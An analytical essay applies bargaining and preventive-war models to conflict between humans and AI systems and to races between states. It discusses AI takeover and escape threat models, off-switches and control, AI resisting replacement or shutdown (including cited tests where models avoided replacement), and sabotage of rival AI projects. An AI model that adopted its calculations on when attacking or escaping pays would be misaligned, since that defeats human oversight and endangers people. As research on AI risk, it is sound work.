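An invented example shows why. A has a 20% chance of winning a war now and would have an 80% chance in the second period. The benefits are worth 1 in each period, a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If B fights at once, it expects 1.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.42. If B waits, it can get at most 1 now and 0.1 in the second period, which is worth 1.09 in total after discounting. So B attacks, and A expects only 0.28.

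Suppose A now offers to give up its growth and stay at 20%, and offers B 0.8 in the first period. In the second, B would expect 0.7 from fighting, so A must offer it at least that much. B gets 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.43, slightly more than from war. A gets 0.47, also more than from war. Chadefaux proves more generally that whenever B would otherwise fight, A does better by leaving capabilities as they are and dividing the benefits according to the present odds.

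A makes all the offers in this model, so the peaceful result doesn't depend on B having bargaining power. The limit works because it takes effect before the second period and changes what A can do then. A promise to behave well wouldn't reduce A's strength, so A could still break it.

This suggests that AI systems with conflicting goals might themselves prefer a cap to an early human attack. But the cap would have to actually make them weaker. If a system could remove a restriction on its deployment faster than humans could respond, accepting the restriction would be only another promise. Chadefaux's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the agreed division of capabilities stays in force until the next period.

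### Why agreements to limit power fail

Chadefaux does not claim that such agreements always work in practice, and spends much of his article on reasons why they may fail.

The basic model assumes that capabilities are good only for fighting, but many sources of power are also valuable in themselves. Territory supplies both income and soldiers, and money can buy either comfort or weapons. A state that gives up growth to reassure its neighbours also loses these other benefits, and Chadefaux doubts that China, for instance, would accept that. The problem seems at least as serious for AI, because the abilities that would help a system win a conflict, such as planning, programming and persuasion, also make it useful.

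Capabilities with several uses need not cause war if both sides value the future equally. Fearon's model of bargaining over territory makes this assumption, and war does not occur in it. Chadefaux changes only this assumption, letting one side be more patient than the other, and finds that war can occur when small gains in territory bring large gains in power.

Suppose A holds 35% of a territory and has an even chance of winning a war. Each further percentage point of territory A gains would raise that chance by two points in the next and final period, and war costs each side 0.05. A cares only about the present period, while B gives both periods equal weight. No division satisfies both sides, because A won't accept less than the 0.45 it expects from fighting, and B won't let A have more than 0.40. Above 0.40, B's losses in the next period would outweigh the cost of fighting now.

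The effect of impatience therefore depends on which side is impatient. In Krainin's condition, where both sides have the same discount factor, more impatience makes slow growth safer. But if only the rising side is impatient, it has little reason to make concessions now for later gains. Chadefaux suggests that a patient autocracy in decline and an impatient rising democracy would be the most dangerous pair, but admits that nobody can observe discount factors directly. An AI system's patience is even harder to estimate, and might depend on whether the system expected its developer to replace it within a year.

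Third parties create a different difficulty, because A may be willing to weaken itself relative to B, but doing so also weakens it relative to a rival, C. In Chadefaux's simplified version, A shares one territory with B and another with C, while B and C have no dealings with each other. Suppose C would have a 70% chance of beating A if A made the concessions B needs. If A fought B instead, A would have an 80% chance of winning, which would reduce C's chance of beating it to 30%, and a 20% chance of losing, which would raise C's chance to 90%. C's chance would then average 42%, so A does 28 percentage points better against C by fighting B than by making concessions. With war costs of 0.1 for each side and a discount factor of 0.9, this gain is more than enough to make A prefer war with B.

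The model leaves out alliances, and Chadefaux does not offer it as a general account of three-sided bargaining. The same incentive could still affect AI. A system that accepted a cap would be weaker against uncapped ones, and a company or government that capped its own systems would be weaker against competitors. A cap on all AI systems would avoid this loss, but more parties would have to agree to it.

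Domestic politics can also prevent an agreement. Voters, religious movements or armies may value a territory or a fleet for its own sake. In 1930, an attacker tried to assassinate Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a naval agreement that nationalists regarded as treason. A later leader may not want to keep a limit that the present one accepted, so the other side has to judge the possible successors too. An AI cap that depended on one government or one company's management would have this weakness. So would a bargain with a particular AI system, if its successors had different aims.

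Finally, some capabilities are hard to hand over or divide. A state can't give away part of its military experience, and the first nuclear weapon changes the balance in a single step. The rising side therefore risks giving up too little to satisfy the declining side, or so much that it leaves itself exposed. Chadefaux thinks intangible capabilities are less of a problem than they appear, because skill and resolve matter mainly in combination with material resources. A side can then reduce its power by giving up material resources, even if it keeps its knowledge. By the same reasoning, limits on the computers that AI systems run on could reduce the systems' power even though people would still know how to build them. Such limits would be less effective if better methods made the remaining computers much more productive.

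### Growth that the other side cannot see

Chadefaux suspects that many limits on power never appear in a treaty, because states hold back from arming when they expect others to respond. Such restraint is central to Debs and Monteiro's 2014 model, which the political scientist Matthew Kocher describes for Political Violence at a Glance. Debs and Monteiro argue that shifts in power large and fast enough to threaten war nearly always result from a state's choice. The Japanese and West German economies grew quickly in the 1980s, but neither country built a powerful military, and the United States never considered their growth a security threat.

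In the model, A gains nothing from a build-up that B can see in time. But if B can't tell whether A is building up, it may attack on suspicion even when there is no build-up. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their main example of a war over a programme that did not exist.

A simple example shows how strongly B must suspect a secret build-up before it attacks. Suppose that the benefits total 1 a year, that war destroys a fifth of them, and that in peace the sides split equally what they save by not fighting. While A's chance of winning a war is 0.2, B gets 0.74 a year. If A secretly raises its chance to 0.5, B will get only 0.50. Fighting now would give B 0.64. Ignoring the short time before the build-up takes effect, B attacks if it thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that A is building, even if A has in fact kept its power constant.

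The two sides cannot sustain complete trust either. If A never built, B would have no reason to attack without proof, but A would then gain by building in secret.

On this view, growth in AI power is partly a choice, since developers decide which systems to train and how widely to deploy them. Humans could deter some dangerous growth if they could see these decisions early enough. But seeing them may not be enough, because developers don't always know how capable a system will be before training it. An AI system that had accepted a cap would also need a way to prove it, or humans could still attack it out of suspicion.

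A cap can be useful even if some secret growth is possible. In the same example, if A could raise its chance only to 0.3 before B noticed, B would still get 0.66 a year in peace. That is more than the 0.64 it could get by fighting, so B would prefer peace even if it was certain that A was cheating. The better humans can verify an AI cap, the smaller the undetected gains from breaking it could be.

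## Applying the models to humans and AI systems: who gains from delay

Slower AI growth lowers the risk of war only if it makes the expected shift in power smaller. Goldstein assumes that power will shift towards AI systems, which gives humans a reason to attack early. On that assumption, a slowdown helps. But humans can use the extra time to strengthen their control over AI systems. If they do this quickly enough, an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs will expect to be weaker later, and the delay gives it a reason to act early.

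### Why AI power may rise quickly

Goldstein's forecast starts from scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to the data and computing power used to train it. He reproduces results from 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues, who found that each tenfold increase in computing power reduces a language model's prediction error by about the same proportion, a pattern that held over many orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore expect better models if they spend more, and Goldstein thinks they will have financial reasons to do so.

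Scaling laws by themselves suggest fairly steady growth. Goldstein also expects jumps, because some capabilities, which researchers call emergent, appear suddenly as models get larger. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that as models were trained with more computing power, they at some point began to manage tasks they previously couldn't do at all. Recursive self-improvement could make growth both faster and less even. If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, each improvement may speed up the next, and Goldstein shares the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that growth could become exponential.

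None of this evidence measures an AI system's chance of winning a fight. Goldstein notes that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers on a test into a chance of victory. A system's capabilities and its power could grow at different rates. It might improve steadily at programming for years and then gain a lot of power in a week, once it could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. A sudden jump on an arithmetic test, on the other hand, might not affect its chances of winning at all. A developer who wanted to smooth the growth of power would therefore have to monitor the few abilities that matter most in a conflict, as well as the smoothness of test scores.

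Goldstein proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities, but doesn't say what rate would be safe or who would enforce the limit. AI systems were already helping to improve AI in 2023, according to a collection of examples he cites, so his proposed ban on recursive self-improvement would also have to distinguish ordinary tools from a loop in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.

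### Growth that nobody concedes

Goldstein supports his view that sudden jumps are especially dangerous by citing Fearon's result that two sides can bargain peacefully while power shifts continuously. But in that model, a state's odds of winning a war change only through its opponent's concessions, each small enough that the opponent would rather make it than fight at the old odds.

Most AI growth instead happens because companies train more capable models that customers will pay for, or that a competitor might otherwise train first. Nobody chooses the size of the improvement so that humans in general will just barely tolerate it, and refusing an AI system's demand would not stop the next training run. Powell's and Krainin's models fit this better because power in them changes on a schedule that bargaining does not affect.

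If power shifts for reasons outside the bargain, the declining side can be better off fighting at the start even when the shift is spread over twelve small monthly steps. Smoothing alone is therefore a weaker remedy than Goldstein's citation of Fearon suggests. Limiting growth rates has better support, because the rate matters even when there are no jumps. Goldstein also quotes a 1987 article in which Levy writes that the preventive motive is "much weaker" if the challenger's potential for growth is limited. That is an argument for a ceiling on total growth, and Krainin's result supports it when both sides are patient.

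Fearon's model does fit one part of AI power, the access that humans grant. When a company lets a system run unattended, spend money or use more computers, it concedes something that may strengthen the system later. Fearon notes that a period in his model includes the time a state needs to turn new territory into military strength. That might take an army months or years, but an AI system might need only minutes to benefit from new access to a network. Humans who then changed their minds would face worse odds in a conflict than they did before granting the access.

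### Self-improvement and off-switches as bargains over power

Goldstein also discusses disputes in which the settlement would shift power. His historical example is the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground would have given either side a decisive advantage. He expects humans and AI systems to disagree over whether the systems may improve themselves. The systems would want this right because greater capability helps with almost any goal, and humans would want to withhold it because it would make the systems more powerful. He sees "no obvious compromise", because even limited self-improvement would shift some power to the systems.

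This conclusion is too strong. Fearon's two states agree to limited power shifts in every period and never fight over them, and in Chadefaux's basic model the sides can always settle a division of capabilities peacefully. Self-improvement is also easy to divide, since humans could allow a certain number of hours of computing for AI research or approve experiments one at a time. The more serious problem is that each grant could make the next one more productive. That resembles Fearon's case of offence dominance, in which small gains lead to further gains until one side has almost nothing. A peaceful compromise could therefore still be very bad for humans.

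An off-switch has the opposite effect. Goldstein points out that agreeing to one makes an AI system less powerful, and he expects compromise to be unusually difficult. The two sides could bargain over how many copies the switch covers or how many people must agree to use it, though a switch seems harder to divide than research time because it either works or fails. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in their law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that even a switch with only some probability of working would be enough to keep an attack risky for an AI system.

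The timing of an off-switch may matter more than its design. Developers can build one into a weak system without its consent, but adding the same switch to a strong system would require it to accept a sudden loss of power. If the strong system expected the change, it would have a reason to resist before the switch was ready.

### How slower growth affects the human motive

As long as humans are the declining side, slower growth in AI capabilities weakens their reason to attack. How much it would have to slow depends on what a fight would destroy, which for humans is likely to change as AI systems gain power.

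While the systems are weak, shutting them down sacrifices little. If a shutdown destroyed only 5% of the benefits, patient humans would have a reason to act, under Powell's formula, over any shift of more than about 5 percentage points. Only very slow growth would remove that motive, but a fight at this stage would also do little damage.

A war fought later could be much worse. Goldstein argues that a war between humans and AI systems would tend to escalate because the two sides lack the shared limits that sometimes restrain human wars. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but AI systems may have neither. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If the prize is worth 1, the total war destroys 80% of it, and by Powell's formula no single shift in power is large enough to make such a war certain. The lack of shared limits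 would therefore make war more destructive, but it could also make a deliberate preventive attack less attractive. Goldstein does not draw this conclusion, and it holds only if the side considering an attack expects the war to become total. Leaders who expected to disable every dangerous system quickly would not be deterred.

Slower growth also carries a risk that Powell's condition does not cover. It prolongs the period in which each side has some chance of winning, and during that period they may fight for reasons unrelated to power shifts, such as a disagreement about who would win. If the risk of war from such misjudgements were 2% a year, it would be about 10% over five years and 33% over twenty. Unless a slowdown also lowered the yearly risk, for instance by giving humans time to measure AI capabilities better, this longer exposure would offset part of the benefit of weakening the preventive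 motive.

The humans who decide whether to act may also not be the ones who would suffer from a war. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI company benefits from shutting down a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its owners want), while the risk of retaliation falls largely on everybody else. The company might therefore act even if humanity as a whole would do better with a deal. Slower growth would do little to change this, because the company would replace the system mainly to get a more useful one, not because it fears the system's future power.

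### When the AI system is the declining side

That commercial motive makes delay risky for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's and a possible replacement whose goals overlap 80%. The owner would much prefer the replacement, and current law lets owners delete, retrain or restrict their systems as they like. A system that expects such treatment has a reason to resist, and Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models tried to avoid replacement.

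Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a single choice for each side. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to attacking each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs don't depend on whether either side's power is growing or declining.

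The argument from here on is an inference from Powell's condition, whereas Goldstein treats AI systems as the rising side. An AI system's chance of winning depends on both its own abilities and what humans can do against it. If developers improve their monitoring, learn to retrain the system reliably, or build a more obedient successor that takes over its work and computers, the system can lose power even while its own abilities are still growing.

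Suppose an AI system has a 0.4 chance of winning a fight now and expects a 0.1 chance next year. Humans are then the rising side, with a chance that goes from 0.6 to 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a war that destroys a fifth of the benefits, Powell's comparison gives

0.95 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.255,

which is just above the threshold of 0.25. The system expects 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = 6.4 from fighting now. Humans could give it everything this year, but from next year on it could count on at most 0.28 a year, because humans could get 0.72 by fighting. The whole package is worth 6.32 to the system today, so it attacks.

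If the same decline took two years, with a chance of 0.25 in between, the system could get as much as 7.0 in peace and would no longer prefer to fight. A slower decline works the same way as a slower rise. But when the AI system is losing power, slowing the shift means slowing the improvement in human control.

The example may understate the problem, because it assumes that a fight next year would still destroy a fifth of the benefits. That loss gives humans a reason to leave the system something, which makes their promise to do so credible. If they could switch it off next year without destroying any benefits, they would have no reason to leave it anything. The most the system could get without fighting would then be all of this year's benefits, worth 1, and it would do better to fight now if its chance of winning were above about 6%. If switching it off still destroyed a fifth of the benefits,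 the system would need a chance above 30%, even if it expected to have no power at all next year.

These numbers assume that the system cares about what happens after its replacement and would not be satisfied with a successor that shared its goals. They also depend on distinguishing one system from AI systems as a group. Many identical copies might act as one side, but a system facing retirement and its more obedient successor would be on opposite sides. Overall AI power could keep rising while any particular system with conflicting goals expected to lose its own power. Humans would then have a reason to act before later generations of AI arrived, and the present system would have a reason to act before it was replaced.

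A slowdown can weaken or strengthen an AI system's motive to act early, depending on what it slows. If successors arrive less often, the present system keeps its position for longer and has less reason to act early. If developers stop improving the system but keep improving their control over it, its position declines faster, which strengthens that motive. A pause in AI development to let safety research catch up would have this second effect on any existing system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, especially if the developers announced the pause in advance.

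This is a reason to slow growth early rather than not at all. A system with almost no chance of winning gives up little by staying peaceful, however quickly its position gets worse. The danger arises when humans quickly tighten control over systems that are already strong. A period without incidents would not prove that the danger had passed, because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, an attacker who can keep the advantage of moving first gains from delay if it can use the time to plan.

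### Matching AI growth to human adaptation

One reply is to aim for a steady balance of power instead of the slowest possible AI growth. Salib and Goldstein argue that peace depends on the relationship between AI and human capabilities, so humans can help preserve peace by becoming more capable. They suggest investing in defence and developing skills that complement those of AI systems.

The strictest limit on AI growth doesn't always produce the smallest shift in power. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, and AI systems have a strength of 2 while humans have 3. The AI side's chance is 0.4. If human defences triple in strength and AI systems don't improve, that chance falls to 2/11, or about 0.18. If both triple, it stays at 0.4 and neither side has a preventive motive. If only the AI systems triple, it rises to two thirds.

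However, the smallest shift is not always best for humans. Few people would choose to keep hostile AI systems at a 40% chance of victory if they could safely lower it. Matching makes most sense once AI systems are strong enough that a sudden decline would be dangerous, and even then humans could let the balance move slowly in their favour. Matching would also require estimates of relative strength that nobody can make accurately today.

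Some defensive measures avoid part of this difficulty because they make war more damaging to AI systems without weakening them much beforehand. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency mechanism that could cripple the production of the most advanced AI chips. Losing these chips might hurt AI systems badly but disrupt human life only modestly. If the declining system in the example above expected to keep only 70% of the benefits after a victory, instead of 80%, its payoff from fighting would drop from 6.4 to 5.6, below the 6.32 it could get from peace. A better off-switch, by contrast, directly reduces the system's power, so it could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent unless it is in place before the system can react.

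Salib and Goldstein worry that people may not adapt fast enough, because human economic advantages over AI systems could disappear within years, while earlier economic changes took decades. They also see a reason for optimism, because AI systems may produce technologies that help people adapt, and may have an interest in doing so if they benefit from human work. Salib and Goldstein don't propose a rate of growth. But if people can retrain and build defences only at a certain speed, that speed is a rough standard for how fast AI capabilities should be allowed to grow.

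### Offering AI systems terms worth waiting for

Another reply is to make peace more valuable to an AI system than an early attack. The obvious offer is a right not to be deleted or retrained, but Salib and Goldstein find such rights unreliable. In their example, humans who put an obedient system to work for human goals could raise its payoff to 1,500 and keep 3,500 for themselves. The system would then prefer obedience to a war worth 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have too little to share, because giving the system more than 1,000 would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

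Humans would also be tempted to break the promise. Salib and Goldstein argue that if humans expected AI systems to grow much stronger, they would have little reason to respect AI rights, because they might do better by attacking first. Slower growth could therefore make human promises more credible, although the article doesn't make this argument. A right against deletion might not be worth much to an AI system in any case, because a company could keep the retired system on file and give almost all of its computers to the successor.

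Salib and Goldstein instead recommend giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A general peace treaty would be unenforceable, since there might be no court left after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small agreements, such as one in which a system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the article's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

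This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general only increase the number of trades needed, but it also limits the total value of even an endless series of trades. If each trade counts for 5% less than the one before, the whole series is worth only 60. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the series is worth more than 5,000 only if the sides make at least 86 trades a year. They may easily make that many, since Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to lead to billions of agreements. But a system that also had an even chance of being replaced each year would need about 1,240 trades a year.

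A fixed retirement date causes a further problem, because cooperation emerges in Salib and Goldstein's model only if the number of rounds is not set in advance. A system that knew which trade was its last would have no later gains to protect, so it might attack at that point, and humans who foresaw this might act earlier. Even without a known end, mutual attack remains an equilibrium in the model, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights while AI systems are still weak, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

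Salib and Goldstein's repeated game also keeps the value of an attack constant, so it doesn't show what happens when power shifts, but Powell's model can. If trade adds 5% to the benefits and war would end it, the system that expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.4 to 0.1 could get 7.3 from peace and 6.4 from fighting. If trade added 25%, the largest single shift that patient sides could settle peacefully would rise from 25 percentage points to about 56. Trade can therefore prevent war over a much larger shift, but contrary to what Salib and Goldstein suggest, it doesn't remove the problem of shifting power.

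Trade offers the least protection to a system that is about to become obsolete, because humans who can buy the same work from its successor lose nothing when they stop trading with the older one. Salib and Goldstein recognise that companies are unlikely to give obsolete, less aligned systems their own bank accounts unless the law requires it. The terms would be worth waiting for only if they included something that a system kept after it stopped being useful, such as property it could still spend on its goals.

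These rights could also increase AI power. In a Guardian interview quoted in *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called AI rights a huge mistake because humans would not be allowed to shut the systems down. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would restrict shutdowns, because it would let AI systems sue over intentional harm. They reply that humans would probably unite to override the rights if AI systems did something frightening enough. But the easier the rights are to override, the less they reassure an AI system that expects to become weaker.

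Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI system could use its earnings to grow stronger until it no longer needed peace. Giving it rights would then have delayed the war and made it worse. They suggest attaching duties to the rights, including a ban on AI systems improving their own capabilities without human oversight. This rule is similar to Goldstein's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement, but a system with rights would have property and contracts to lose if it broke the rule.

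The evidence cited that trade promotes peace comes from human societies. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involves a trading partner that may be obsolete within a year. The approach also requires AI systems that respond to incentives. A reader of Goldstein's online summary compared AI to a hurricane, with which nobody can negotiate. If that is right, neither better terms nor slower growth would make AI systems less likely to choose conflict, and a slowdown would help only by giving humans more time to prepare.

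### Capability held back and released later

Developers who don't want to slow research might cap deployment instead. This keeps AI power low while the restrictions hold, but the gap between what the systems can do and what they are allowed to do grows.

Suppose new capabilities would raise the AI side's chance of winning by 0.05 a year for six years, from 0.2 to 0.5. If developers release each improvement when it is ready, each yearly step is well below Powell's threshold. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a war that destroys a fifth of the benefits, humans could get as much as 14.1 in peace, compared with 12.8 from fighting at the start. If developers hold everything back for six years and then release it at once, the chance rises by 0.3 in a single step. Humans would then do better to fight in the year before the release, like the declining side in the earlier one-year rise.

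Humans who controlled the release would not need to fight, because they could postpone it again or spread it out. The danger arises when the people who fear a release cannot control it. A company might lift its restrictions to win customers, a thief might copy the model, or the system might escape. Power could then shift very fast. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI system can copy itself instantly, so a few confined copies could become many as soon as enough computers were available.

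The longer developers hold capability back, the more reliable the restrictions have to be. Benson and Smith's formula for an alliance that may take effect in any given year gives a rough estimate of the reliability needed. Suppose humans enjoy all the benefits while a system is confined, but each year the restrictions may fail, after which the AI side can dictate terms. Humans would prefer waiting to fighting as long as the yearly chance of failure was below 47% with one year of held-back growth, 16% with three years, and 8% with six. The formula treats the amount of held-back growth as fixed, so these limits are too high if it is still increasing.

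Restrictions also affect the confined system's motives. It has a reason to wait if it expects more freedom in steps, but a reason to try to escape while it can if it expects developers to replace it before they relax the restrictions. A schedule of gradual release could reduce both sides' motives to act early, provided the developers kept to it and each step was small enough to reverse. The developers would have to give up the option of waiting until they were confident that the system was safe and then lifting all the restrictions at once.

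## Competition between developers and between states

A developer that slows down alone delays the most advanced AI only until a competitor catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Whoever pauses gives up customers, income and military potential in the meantime. A slowdown meant to reduce the risk of conflict between humans and AI systems could therefore weaken the developers and states most worried about that risk without slowing AI development overall.

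The problem gets worse as the number of companies grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by developers who dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one went ahead. A government can restrain all the companies on its territory by law, so that none of them loses business to a less careful one, but no authority can restrain rival states in this way.

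In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for reaching superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, answer this objection with a model in which a purely self-interested state can do better by pausing.

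### A race between two states

The two players are a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. In the model's formulas, a state that pauses keeps developing superintelligence, but more slowly and with enough precautions to remove all risk, and it may still finish first. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a disastrous outcome.

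A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, if the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the winner takes everything. If either state causes a loss of control, both lose C. C can be greater than 1, so a state can lose more from a catastrophe than it gains from a safe win.

If both make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

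P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about who will win. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.15 of lead, so a Laggard that is 0.15 behind can draw level by racing while the Frontrunner pauses. If w is a state's chance of winning, s its own level of safety and s′ its rival's (1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing), the state expects

w[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − w)[s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

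The table applies this formula to two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

| Choices | State's payoff if C = 1 | State's payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.572 | 0.327 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.060 | −0.185 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.025 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a mutual pause. This is the usual argument that a moratorium cannot work. When C is 3, each state does best by copying the other. A mutual pause and a mutual race are then both stable, because neither state gains by switching alone.

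In general, a state whose rival pauses should pause too if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))q − 1,

and a state whose rival races should still pause if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)q − 1.

Here s is 0.85, B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. With the numbers above, the right-hand sides are 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "strategic worlds" by their stable outcomes. In the world they call Preemption, both states race; the name refers to racing ahead, not to attacking. Evenly matched states are in this world if C is below 1.59. If C is between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in the world of Trust, where both will pause only if each believes the other will. If C is above 8.86, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

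The fourth world, Subversion, requires a lead. If the Frontrunner is 0.2 ahead, it wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the Frontrunner pauses even if the Laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from a catastrophe. The Laggard races because it would have only a 12% chance of winning if it paused too. When C is above 3.56, both states pause.

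A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.81, instead of 1.59. Doubling σ, which measures how much luck matters compared with a lead or a burst of speed, has a similar effect because a state gains less from racing when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formulas assume that somebody always wins.

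None of these thresholds is high if C stands for human extinction. It matters more whether leaders believe the 15% figure. If they thought racing carried only a 1% risk for the same extra speed, C would have to be about 38, instead of 1.59, before evenly matched states could sustain a mutual pause. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that pausing removes the whole risk. A pause that reduced the risk less for the same loss of speed would be harder to justify.

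Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite opinion polls, including one in 2023 in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit that year, and the safety institutes that governments then founded. This is weak evidence about leaders who have to choose between safety and a military advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. The model also treats each state as a single actor, while a party facing an election within four years may give little weight to a later catastrophe. (The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.)

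### How a slowdown changes the motives of states

In the race model, a leader that pauses alone can restart the race. Suppose C is 2.5 and the Frontrunner, 0.2 ahead, pauses while the Laggard keeps racing. Once the gap narrows to about 0.15, the Frontrunner does better to race again, and both race until the gap falls to about 0.07. A mutual pause can hold only after that, and only if the two states trust each other. This example applies a one-off game several times in succession, which Roussel and colleagues don't do. They name a version played over time as an extension for later work.

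The model doesn't include attacks between states, but Powell's analysis of preventive war suggests when one state might want to attack another. Suppose a leading state has a 60% chance of winning a conflict with its main rival. If both develop AI at full speed, the leader expects its chance to rise to 90%, so the rival has a motive to attack before then. If the leader slows down alone, its chance might instead fall to 40%. The slowdown would then reduce humans' motive to attack AI systems early but give the leading state a motive to attack its rival's AI programme.

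A full war between nuclear powers would probably destroy so much that, by Powell's formula, no single shift in power could make it certain. Sabotage would do much less damage, so a much smaller shift could provoke it, just as a small shift could give humans a reason to shut down weak AI systems. The motive for sabotage is somewhat weaker than the formula implies, because sabotage only gains time, while war in Powell's model settles the dispute for good. Still, preventive motives between states seem likely to appear first as sabotage, and the victim might retaliate by other means.

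If both states slowed at the same rate, their relative power might not change, and neither would have a new motive for preventive conflict. The follower might agree to this if it feared falling further behind, because it would gain from freezing the gap. If it expected to catch up, it would lose by freezing it and could reasonably see the proposal as an attempt to make the leader's advantage permanent. American statements may encourage this suspicion. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

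In the race model, too, a pause freezes the leader's advantage. When both states pause, a Laggard that is 0.2 behind still has only a 12% chance of winning, so it joins only if C is at least 3.56, compared with 1.59 for an evenly matched state. Sharing the benefits would lower the Laggard's threshold to 1.28 if the loser could count on half of what the winner gets.

A fixed ceiling affects the gap differently from equal slowing, because a follower can keep growing until it reaches the ceiling. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed ceiling would cost the United States its technological lead. But the ceiling applies to training new systems, and countries could keep using existing ones. If the leader had already trained a system above the ceiling, it would keep part of its advantage, because a follower without one might never be allowed to train it.

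### Sabotage as a brake

States' motives for preventive conflict might themselves slow the growth of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the major powers already have the means to stop any project aimed at dominating the others. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

One argument is that a state racing to superintelligence endangers everybody if it loses control of the system, and has its rivals at its mercy if it keeps control. Either way, the rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this will not start, or will proceed slowly and openly enough to reassure the others.

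Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures against an AI project. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Agents could then covertly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. More open cyberattacks could damage the cooling or power supply of its data centres. The next steps would be physical strikes on data centres and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also think burying a large project to protect it would take three to five times as long as normal construction, and rivals could sabotage the work during that time.

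Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning recursive self-improvement without human researchers. It would also shift power between humans and AI systems faster than any other development. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human, copied 10,000 times. Even a tenfold overall acceleration would compress ten years of progress into one. If fear of sabotage led states to avoid such a recursion, AI power would grow more slowly and perhaps more evenly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence, but they don't intend it to last for decades.

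"Superintelligence Strategy" favors deterrence through the threat of sabotage over a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid and nobody can yet verify compliance. Each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. According to the paper, the threat of sabotage would also give states the leverage to demand inspections, and everybody would benefit from distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

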